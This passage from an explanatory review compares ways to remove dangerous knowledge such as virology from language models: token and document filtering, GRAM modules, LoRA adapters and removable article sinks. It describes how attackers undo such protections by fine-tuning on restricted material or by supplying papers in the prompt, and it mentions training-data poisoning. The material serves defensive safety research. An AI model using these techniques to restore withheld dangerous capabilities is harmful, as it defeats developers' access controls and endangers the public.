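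Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Language models can learn from very short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from the occasional quoted phrase. Rathi and Radford's models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the two researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

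The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a describable topic. Rathi and Radford found 600 features related to medicine in an existing Google model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word. Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used it on a sample and trained a small classifier to imitate it.

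Medical tokens were handled in one of two ways during training. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical terms from the words around them.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering at many thresholds, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text. They then measured, for each model size, how many times less computation an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as the filtered one. For the largest model, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

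These factors resemble the inverse of Roland and colleagues' compute ratio, so a factor of 30 would correspond to a ratio of about 0.03. But the two measures aren't interchangeable, because Rathi and Radford compare fully trained models of different sizes, whereas the compute ratio is based on earlier points in a single training run. The factor of 7,000 also needs some caution, because it appears to come from extending a fitted line beyond the models tested. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the largest model took roughly 870 times as much computation as the smallest, so a model with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would be smaller than any in the reported range.

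Tests that don't depend on loss support the overall result. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the token-filtered models answered common health questions in their own words, a judging model rated their answers about ten times less correct than the baseline's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no effect on other subjects.

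Both kinds of filtering also became more effective as the models grew, but only relative to unfiltered models of the same size, as in Roland and colleagues' experiments. A filter that makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model useless for medicine might not do the same for a model hundreds of times larger.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. They trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for refusal. This is less useful for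 telling two missing subjects apart, and simple classifiers built on the filtered models' activations struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants to send virology questions to one verification process and nuclear physics questions to another might therefore need a separate system to sort them.

### How long the ignorance lasts

An attacker who has a model's weights can try to teach it the content that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biology documents related to WMDP-Bio for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Other researchers had usually undone those added safeguards within several hundred steps.

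For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking, a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations whenever the restricted subject comes up. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores unchanged. Fine-tuning apparently restored access to knowledge the circuit-broken model still had, whereas the filtered models had learned little of it in the first place.

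O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. The 300 million tokens involved amount to about 0.05% of the original training text, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and documents with truly dangerous instructions might take more expertise to assemble. It is still unclear how much such material an attacker would need.

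Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues did. They measured how much medical text each protected model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a 1.8-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, another unlearning method, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. The smaller advantage could be because the two studies set different targets, or because medicine is a much broader subject and probably leaves more traces in documents that pass a filter. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to catch up, whichever method had protected them.

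Rathi and Radford suggest using this relearning to train the withheld content back into a copy of the filtered model for trusted users, while offering the filtered model itself to the public. The developer then doesn't need a separate full training run for each group. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer that holds the data but still expensive for an attacker. Branched LoRA training applies the same idea but uses an adapter instead of a second model.

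Filtering seems to work less well against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime, while scientific knowledge consists of specific facts found in a small share of documents. If that is right, filtering should work best on capabilities that depend on such facts.

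### Skills that no document contains

Computer security fits that description poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and found it a step up from earlier frontier models. The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when it was told to and given access to them.

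Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

One of its discoveries shows how little specialist knowledge an attack may require. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could report a start so far off that a subtraction overflowed, meaning the result was too large for the space set aside for it. OpenBSD then treated the same number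 as both too low and too high, deleted the only entry in its list, tried to add to the list anyway, and crashed.

To find this flaw, a model has to read code closely, know how computers store whole numbers, and understand a published networking standard. Ordinary programming courses and manuals cover all of this, so a filter that removed every page about hacking would leave that material in place. The filter also couldn't have removed a description of the flaw, because nobody had found the flaw yet.

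Carlini and colleagues' explanation is Anthropic's account of its own model, and it was not tested on a filtered version. Large amounts of web text and code would normally include a good deal about security, even if nobody selected it for that reason. Some of Mythos Preview's attacks used well-documented techniques, and a model that had never read about them might find flaws but struggle to exploit them. Still, a comparison with an earlier model supports Anthropic's explanation. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Opus 4.6 had presumably read much of the same security literature, so its failures probably had more to do with skill than with missing facts.

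Virology is a better candidate for removal. Researchers learn from experiments which mutations let a virus infect a new kind of cell, and they report them in a limited number of papers. A model can't work these mutations out from good general reasoning and school biology alone. It also can't easily check a guess, because testing an idea about a virus takes a laboratory and often weeks. Mythos Preview, by contrast, could run the software it was examining, test an idea within minutes and try again. Even so, virology has no sharp border with the rest of biology.

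This difficulty is called entanglement, an overlap between a capability the developer wants to remove and others it wants to keep. Anthropic describes it as a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM, since some dual-use capabilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The way developers choose restricted data adds to the problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, which isn't necessarily the text that makes a model good at medicine. Similarly, a GRAM module for documents labeled "cybersecurity" can capture what is distinctive about them, but much of a model's cybersecurity skill may come from the ordinary code in the core data.

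Experiments on trained models suggest that ordinary training already separates some abilities. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, switched off up to three attention heads in models with about 3 billion parameters, looking for combinations that improved performance on a given task. In one model, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They also cite earlier work in which removing a few heads badly damaged one task and largely spared unrelated ones. But the tasks were things like arithmetic, programming and reading comprehension, which are easier to separate than two uses of one skill, such as repairing a flaw and exploiting it.

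Nguyen and colleagues explain their result with a small mathematical example, which also shows what happens when two tasks share an input. Let *U*, *V* and *W* each be +1 or −1 at random, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be fixed positive numbers. In the first task the model receives *U* and *V* and should output *bV*. In the second it receives *U* and *W* and should output *aU* + *cW*. The model does best on the first task if it ignores *U*, but on the second it needs to multiply *U* by *a*. Because it has to multiply *U* by the same number in both tasks, the best compromise is *a*/2, which leaves a squared error of *a*²/4 on each task.

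Nguyen and colleagues prove that ordinary training can concentrate the response to *U* in particular attention heads. Removing that response cuts the first task's error to zero and raises the second's to *a*². The tasks can be separated here because they require conflicting responses to *U*. If both tasks needed the same response, as repairing and attacking software both need careful reading of code, removing it would harm both.

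### Looking up or working out what is missing

Even when filtering succeeds, a capable model might make up for the missing knowledge. Someone could put virology papers in the prompt, or the model could find them with a search tool. A future model might keep learning after deployment, or work out the missing facts from what it does know.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models trained on filtered data could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still read and use them when they were supplied. O'Brien later wrote on the forum LessWrong that aggressive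 filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He was concerned that companies releasing open-weight models treat it as a robust solution.

Roland and colleagues answer this objection in their blog post, for both filtering and GRAM. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, all its input passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can notice that someone is giving it large amounts of virology and step in before it produces dangerous instructions. They also argue that learning in context is expensive, because the model may have to process millions of tokens of virology that a fully trained model would already have learned. In their view, withholding the knowledge is never worse than leaving it in and usually makes misuse more expensive.

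Rathi and Radford argue that a model that has to reconstruct a dangerous virology answer must write out a long chain of reasoning, whereas a model that knows virology can answer in a few lines. The longer reasoning gives a monitoring system much more to examine. But they think filtering could become less effective at larger scales, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that slip through a filter or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

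The argument that attackers would need substantial resources to restore missing knowledge is strongest for broad expertise and weakest for single facts. Learning to plan a virology project might take a whole library, but in O'Brien and colleagues' test one abstract was enough to answer a question, and processing an abstract takes very little compute. An attacker who knows which paper to supply may need little else. A novice who doesn't know would have to rely on the model to find it, and a model without virology might be worse at judging which papers matter. None of these experiments measured the difference between the two cases.

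Monitoring is also the kind of safeguard that removable modules are meant to supplement. A classifier that reliably caught every dangerous use of supplied papers would probably also catch dangerous questions to an unfiltered model, so filtering would add little. Current classifiers sometimes fail, so filtering still helps by forcing an attacker to supply the material as well as get past the monitor.

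Neither reply helps much with open-weight models, because the developer can't see what users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. But every defence they tested failed when they fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. That attack requires changing the weights, which a user of a hosted model can do only if the developer offers fine-tuning or someone steals the model.

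## One training run compared with many filtered models

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM by training the filtered models it is meant to replace and comparing them with a single GRAM model set to each profile in turn. They used children's stories first, then scientific papers and code. The scores are compute ratios, and a score of 1 means a model does as well as an ordinary model of the same size fully trained on all the data. Each figure is an average of three training runs unless noted otherwise.

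### Children's stories with removable topics

The stories come from SimpleStories, a collection of about 2 million short texts written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. The researchers used the first four topics in alphabetical order as their restricted domains: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics formed the core data. These four topics don't need restricting in practice, but the labels are reliable and a 26-million-parameter model is small enough to train many times.

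Filtering required training five models, one on the 44 core topics alone and four on the core plus one restricted topic each. GRAM required one training run on all the data. The table also includes two forms of branched training, one with LoRA adapters and one that fine-tunes a complete copy of the core model for each topic. MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method, trains the finished all-data model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when given text from a removed topic.

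| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM comes closest to filtering, and its scores are close to the filtered models' on individual topics as well as on average. Across all 25 combinations of five profiles and five kinds of story, GRAM's score differs from that of the corresponding filtered model by at most 0.04.

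Both methods have forget scores far above 0, even though the filtered models never saw a story on the removed topics. The scores for each topic help explain why. The first two columns of figures are for the profile with all four topics removed, and the last is for the profile that includes only the topic being scored.

| Topic | Filtered model, topic left out | GRAM, module off | GRAM, module on |
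|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Most of a story about aliens is ordinary English, which a model can learn from the other 44 topics. The all-data baseline needed most of its training run to learn ordinary English well, so a fully trained filtered model scores as if it were at least 60% of the way through the baseline's run. It falls behind only on what is specific to aliens. Stories set in the past apparently contain little that other stories lack, since even a model trained without any reaches 0.90. GRAM's module for bygone eras does switch on, but it holds almost nothing the rest of the model lacks, and it raises the score by only about 0.02, no more than the measurement uncertainty.

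Training on one restricted topic can also improve a model's score on another. The filtered model that trained on bygone eras scored 0.89 on cultural traditions, compared with 0.84 for the model that trained on neither. Training on cultural traditions raised the score on bygone eras from 0.90 to 0.93. Both differences are small, and the second is within the error margins, but the direction makes sense because stories about old customs overlap with stories about old times. GRAM's scores also rose, by 0.01 each.

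Sample continuations illustrate what a score of about 0.69 means in practice. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. In GRAM's story with the alien module on, he finds a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, he looks out of the window and sees tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model's story also has a robot. Both robot stories are about as fluent as the one with the alien, so a reader who didn't know the topic was missing might not notice.

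DEMix predicts everything badly, so its low forget score is not a success. When Roland and colleagues ran its deadlines expert alone, it produced "time was running out, and time was running out". They blame DEMix's poor results on the lack of a shared core. This explains its scores on restricted topics better than its core score, since the general expert trained on 44 topics and still reached only 0.25. They left DEMix out of the experiments on real data.

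The LoRA adapters did worse than GRAM on core stories (0.84 against 0.94), probably in part because of the compute budget. All the methods except filtering had the same budget, and the branched methods had to divide it between the core model and four later rounds of training, one for each topic. The four topics also make up a larger share of the stories than the restricted domains do of the real data, so the later rounds used more of the budget.

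A developer might want to restrict many more than four domains, so the researchers trained GRAM with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 removable topics. They kept these topics' combined share of the training text at 20%, so that adding topics would not change the balance between restricted and core stories. Core performance stayed at around 0.88, and retain performance stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Forget performance ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat as the number of topics grew. The researchers had expected this rise because splitting a fixed share of the text among more modules leaves less for each.

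Twenty on-off switches allow 2²⁰ profiles, or just over a million. Filtering would need 21 training runs just to offer the core alone and the core with each single topic. GRAM has the advantage in training but requires some extra storage. At 1.6 million weights each, its 20 modules together have more weights than the ordinary 26-million-parameter model, even though no more than one module needs to run at a time.

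### Scientific papers and code

For the main experiment, the researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of core data. Educational web pages made up 83% of the training text, code in languages other than Lisp 15%, and general scientific papers 1%. The remaining 1% consisted of four restricted sets of about 40 million tokens each:

- Virology papers from Europe PMC, an archive of life-science literature.
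- Papers on nuclear physics, from a preprint server and from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.
- Papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, from the same preprint server.
- Lisp code from The Stack, a public collection of source code.

The core data includes general scientific papers as a control. A model that had never seen a paper would predict virology papers badly just because their layout, citation style and mathematical notation were unfamiliar. The researchers converted the general papers from PDF to text in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a drop in performance would mainly reflect missing subject matter.

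Lisp stands in for specialised code. Its many nested parentheses make it look unlike most other programming languages, and the researchers could identify it reliably by file type. It is a convenient test of whether a module can hold a skill the rest of the data doesn't teach, though it least resembles a danger to the public of the four domains.

The researchers assigned labels by dataset, so any web page about influenza or computer viruses counted as core data. Every model therefore learned something about all the restricted subjects except perhaps Lisp. Filtering in this experiment meant leaving out a collection of research papers, which is narrower than removing all the training text on virology. The researchers also did not select any of the sets for dangerous content.

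The table shows averages over the five profiles, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.01 |
| GRAM | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.01 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.01 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.15 |

Removing a GRAM module works about as well as never training on the papers. The difference in forget performance is about 0.01, and the intervals for core performance overlap widely. MaxEnt has the lowest forget score, but a little fine-tuning undoes most of its effect.

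More surprisingly, GRAM scores higher than filtering on the domains left on, by 0.97 to 0.82. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four restricted domains, while each filtered model is trained on only one. Papers on nuclear physics, for example, may help a model predict papers on cryptography. The training set-up may account for more of the difference. Under its p_af setting, GRAM trained on each domain three or four times as often as the domain's share of the data would imply. The filtered models also appear to have been trained with a method of combining batches that the researchers later found to hinder learning on small domains. In a check at 200 million parameters, that method alone lowered the restricted-domain score of an ordinary model trained on all the data to 0.76. With a better training set-up, filtering would probably score well above 0.82, so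 the experiment is better evidence that GRAM can match filtering on retained domains than that it can beat it.

The average forget score of 0.54 combines very different results. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The baseline had reached the same Lisp score after 7% of its training and the same cybersecurity score after about three quarters. The LoRA adapters showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72.

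The figures also give a rough estimate for virology, the researchers' most frequent example. If a removed domain scores about the same whichever other module is on, then 0.54 is the average of the four domains, and virology must be at about 0.69. The three scientific domains would then average 0.70, and Lisp alone would bring the overall average down to 0.54. On a loss curve with α at 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, a ratio of 0.69 means the loss is about 4% higher. The researchers measured only how well the models predict the next token and never gave them virology questions or tasks, which Anthropic lists among the limits of the work.

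Filtering leaves the model with nearly the same high scores, so GRAM is not the cause of them. The scores show that a model can learn a lot about cybersecurity papers from web pages, ordinary code and papers on other subjects. The Lisp result is encouraging for a company that wants to keep an unusual codebase out of its public model. But removing 40 million tokens of cybersecurity papers takes away relatively little capability, whichever method the developer uses.

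The LoRA adapters, like GRAM's modules, can run at partial strength without affecting core performance. Other researchers had already shown that adapters added after training can be scaled this way. It is more surprising that GRAM's modules can, because they were always either fully on or fully off during training. The range of adjustment depends on the domain. For Lisp it covers nearly the whole scale, but for cybersecurity the lowest setting is already at 0.76.

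### Adapters on a filtered model do as well

In this experiment, LoRA adapters on a filtered model perform about as well as GRAM with the same training compute. The adapters did slightly better on retained and removed domains, and GRAM did slightly better on core data. The differences on retained domains and core data are well within the margins of error. A developer who looked only at these results would have little reason to choose GRAM, since LoRA is already widely used.

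Both methods produced all five profiles with the computation of one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs. A model with a module or adapter running does slightly more computation per token than the baseline, so the researchers shortened its training to keep the total the same. Fine-tuning a complete copy of the filtered model for each domain gave similar scores with the same amount of training computation, but the developer would have to store and serve five full models.

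In the abstract of an earlier version, Roland and colleagues reported that their method "preserves capabilities better than LoRA". They then called it gradient-routed mixture-of-experts and had tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. In the final version, they report that the two methods are comparable and describe LoRA, with a well-chosen mixture of data, as a strong baseline. They don't explain the change, but they may have tuned LoRA more carefully, which can easily affect whether a new method appears better.

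The test conditions probably favoured the adapters. Each domain had only 40 million tokens, which suits an adapter because it has few weights in which to store what it learns. Other researchers have found that LoRA falls behind full training when the extra training is long, and Roland and colleagues also expect that it may not keep up then. A real virology collection could be many times larger, and a developer might train on it more than once.

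The methods all came close to filtering, which was not obvious in advance given how different they are. Earlier work found that adding a subject late in training, as the branched methods do, makes a model worse at what it learned before, whereas mixing it in from the start avoids this. Yet the LoRA models were not noticeably worse on core data. This is probably because the restricted data made up just 1% of the total, so when and how the model was trained on it hardly mattered. The methods' results could differ more with a larger share of restricted data or several passes over the data.

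### Several modules at once

A vetted user may need more than one restricted capability. A government laboratory that studies pathogens and radiation, for example, would want both the virology and nuclear physics modules on. GRAM never ran more than one module at a time during training, so there was no guarantee that two or more would work together.

Roland and colleagues tested this by switching on all four. The table compares that setting with the profile in which only virology is on.

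| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | off | 0.95 | off | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | off | 0.96 | off | 0.83 |
| Lisp | off | 0.84 | off | 0.84 |

With all four adapters on, the LoRA model became worse at virology and at general text. GRAM held up much better. Its core performance fell by 0.06 and its virology score by 0.04, which the margins of error could explain, though both drops are in the same direction as LoRA's. Roland and colleagues say in their blog post that GRAM's capabilities "combine cleanly", a slightly stronger claim than these figures support. If the drop in core performance is real, the users the developer trusts most would get a model slightly worse at general text than the one anonymous users get.

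The researchers say they have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. One possibility is that each LoRA adapter separately learns its own correction to the same frozen model. If all the adapters for scientific papers learn to push the model towards academic prose, adding them together pushes it too far. GRAM's modules train alongside a core that is still changing and has already learned some academic prose from half of the restricted batches, so each module may need to make less of that shared correction. GRAM also switches on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, which trains the core and the modules not to interfere much with each other. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it.

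Anthropic says GRAM produces a model that "can be configured 16 different ways". The experiments on real data tested six of these: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. The other ten are the six pairs and the four sets of three. They would probably score between the single-module and four-module configurations, because GRAM lost so little even with all four modules on. But a laboratory that needs both virology and nuclear physics would be using a combination with no published results.

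### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

An 800-million-parameter model is far smaller than the models developers sell, so the trend with size matters more than the result at any one size. The researchers trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion, from about 1 billion tokens to 99 billion. This follows the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that scaling the two together makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The restricted data stayed at 1% of the core data.

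At each size, the researchers compared GRAM and LoRA with just one filtered model, trained on the core and virology data. The table gives the forget scores for that profile and the core scores of GRAM and the filtered model.

| Parameters | Forget, filtering | Forget, GRAM | Forget, LoRA | Core, filtering | Core, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
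| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The forget scores fall steadily with model size for all three methods, so larger models lose more of the restricted domains relative to a baseline of their own size. GRAM also gets closer to filtering, from 0.04 worse at 50 million parameters to practically equal at 5 billion. On core data, GRAM was behind filtering by 0.01 to 0.03 at all seven sizes. A gap this small would be too small to mean anything for a single pair of models, but because it appeared at every size, GRAM probably does reduce general ability slightly. LoRA was another 0.01 to 0.02 behind GRAM on core data, but it removed the restricted domains slightly better at every size.

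The forget scores in this experiment are averages over Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The results at 800 million parameters confirm this, since the scores of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.76 for cybersecurity and 0.65 for nuclear physics average 0.49. Virology was switched on in the tested profile, so the forget scores don't include it, although both blog versions of the work describe the experiment as showing that larger models fall further behind on virology once the capability is removed. Virology may well follow the same trend. Lisp's score was already so low that it had little further to fall. If it was still near 0.07 at 5 billion parameters, cybersecurity and nuclear physics must have averaged about 0.6.

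Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the trend. A small model trained on little text spends most of its training learning grammar and common words. These help with every domain, and the model can learn them from core data alone. A larger model gets past this stage and starts to learn specialist content, which a model trained without the restricted papers can't learn.

Despite this trend, larger reduced models predict the removed domains better in absolute terms. The 5-billion-parameter model with a forget score of 0.42, for example, is likely to predict them much better than a fully trained 50-million-parameter model with every module on.

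Rathi and Radford found in their filtering experiments that loss on the removed subject still follows a power law as models grow, only with a smaller exponent. A short calculation shows how a gap can then widen while the reduced model keeps improving. Suppose an ordinary model trained with computation *C* has a loss of *aC*^(−α) on the subject, and a filtered one has *bC*^(−β), with β smaller than α. The ordinary model matches the filtered one with a smaller amount of computation, *C*′, where the two losses are equal:

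*aC*′^(−α) = *bC*^(−β)

Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives the fraction of the computation that an ordinary model would need:

*C*′ / *C* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/α) · *C*^(β/α − 1)

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent on the right is negative and the fraction shrinks as *C* grows. The filtered model's loss, *bC*^(−β), shrinks too. The compute ratio behaves similarly to this fraction, though it isn't quite the same.

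For access control, the public model's absolute capability matters more than how far it falls short of the full version. A developer wants the public version to be unable to help with a dangerous project, however capable the full version is. A future reduced model could be better at virology than today's full models. The module would then still give one group of users a more capable model than the other, but both models would be capable enough to be dangerous.

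The forget score also declines slowly. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters and training text each grew about a hundredfold, so computation grew roughly ten thousandfold. The filtered model's forget score fell from 0.67 to 0.42, and only 0.01 of that drop came between 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. That last step might be noise, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at those two sizes, or the curve might be flattening out. Researchers would need to train much larger models to tell.

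With virology on, GRAM's virology score rose from 0.94 for the smallest model to 1.02 at 2 billion parameters, then jumped to 1.51 at 5 billion. The filtered model scored 1.01 at that size. The researchers consider the jump an anomaly caused by a change in how the training code combined batches, and they added a dotted line to the graph to show their guess at the correct value.

GRAM's claimed saving of four fifths of the computation at every size is calculated from the number of profiles, because only one of the five filtered models was trained at most of these sizes. The calculation is sound, but the evidence that GRAM matches filtering across sizes comes from a single profile.

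### Removing a topic or a single article

Ghosal and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for NULLs, the models that assign each source of text its own selection of sink neurons. They compared NULLs with models retrained without the source, measuring both loss and answers to questions about specific facts.

Of their two tests, the one on the Harry Potter novels is closer to GRAM's. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven books, and another model of the same size on the web text alone. With the sinks for the books switched off, the first model did no better than the second at predicting text from the novels or answering 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them. Given the opening of the first novel, the first model with the sinks on wrote a continuation that included Hogwarts and other names from the series that weren't in the prompt.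 With the sinks off, its continuation turned into an account of a city council meeting.

The other experiment treats every article on English Wikipedia as a separate source. Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles, repeated seven times for a total of roughly 32 billion tokens. They then picked out sentences that state facts and had GPT-5 turn each into a fill-in-the-blank question with several plausible but wrong answers.

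They scored each question with a measure called the truth ratio. For a question *q* with correct answer *a* and a set *W* of wrong answers *w*, it is

TR = P(*a* | *q*)^(1/|*a*|) / average over *W* of P(*w* | *q*)^(1/|*w*|)

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and |*a*| is the number of tokens in it. The exponent makes long and short answers comparable, since each added token can only lower an answer's probability. If a correct answer of two tokens has a probability of 0.04, its adjusted probability is 0.2. If the adjusted probabilities of the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 2. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

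The researchers sampled 200 facts that occur in several articles and 200 that occur in only one. For each fact, they removed the article it came from by activating the sinks of the most similar article instead. The truth ratios hardly changed for the shared facts, but most dropped to nearly zero for the facts found only in the removed article. Two post-hoc unlearning methods failed this test because, as they trained the model to forget an article, it lost facts from related articles about as quickly as facts from the target.

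After an article was removed, the model still got right a few facts found only in that article. Those facts might have leaked into the shared backbone, where no one could remove them. To find out, Ghosal and colleagues tested the same facts on a model retrained without the article. The retrained model also got some of them right, and the researchers call these inferred facts. For example, a model might correctly guess a little-known footballer's nationality from his name and the clubs he played for, if other articles describe the clubs.

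After the researchers separated the inferred facts from the rest, the NULLs model's results matched the retrained model's in all three categories. Both models lost the facts that only the removed article could supply and kept the inferred and shared facts. The retrained model's low score in the first category is partly due to the definition, because the researchers put a fact there when that model got it wrong. The NULLs model's low score is the real result, because the definition did not require it.

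This precision doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general performance much. On four standard tests of reading, science and everyday reasoning, NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary transformer 55.5%, a difference within the error margins. But models this size do poorly on these tests, so a small loss would not show up. On one test with two possible answers per question, NULLs scored 53% and the ordinary model 51%, hardly better than guessing.

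Removing a module cannot stop a model from inferring some of the withheld facts from the rest of its training data. A publisher who asks for an article's removal has little cause to complain about this, but it is a harder problem for a developer who withholds virology papers, because a fact inferred from general biology is just as useful to an attacker as a memorised one. The Wikipedia model had 1 billion parameters, and the facts were mostly about people, places and events. A more capable model would probably infer more from the same remaining text.

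## Experiments with missing or wrong labels

In the comparisons so far, every document carried the correct label for its source. A developer that trains a commercial model on trillions of tokens can't count on having correct labels. Experts can read only a sample, so the developer labels the rest with keyword lists, rules of thumb and small classifiers, which make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite the hazardous-biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues as an example. When its threshold was low enough to catch 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. A developer who used it as a filter would therefore remove more harmless text than hazardous text.

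Documents that a classifier misses may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. A classifier that misses a fixed share of virology papers lets through more of them as the dataset grows. If the same pattern holds for these papers, classifiers have to keep improving to give the same protection. Ordinary papers may have a weaker effect than poisoned documents, though, because attackers design poisoned documents to influence the model.

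### What one mislabelled paper does

If a classifier mislabels a virology paper as general text, filtering leaves the paper in the training data of every model, including the one for anonymous users, and the paper can change any of the weights. Branched LoRA training has the same weakness, because the core model trains on the paper before any adapter exists.

Gradient routing does little better if the developer treats the paper as definitely safe. SGTM's reserved weights are off for such text, so they can't learn from the paper. GRAM's virology module is usually off too. Routing helps only if the developer marks the paper as unlabelled, because the paper then runs through the whole network and the virology module is at least active.

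The opposite error is to label a page about gardening as virology. A filter discards the page. SGTM trains only the reserved weights on it, so the full model learns from the page but the reduced model does not. GRAM, with the settings used on real data, also updates the core on about half of the batches labeled as virology.

### Absorption

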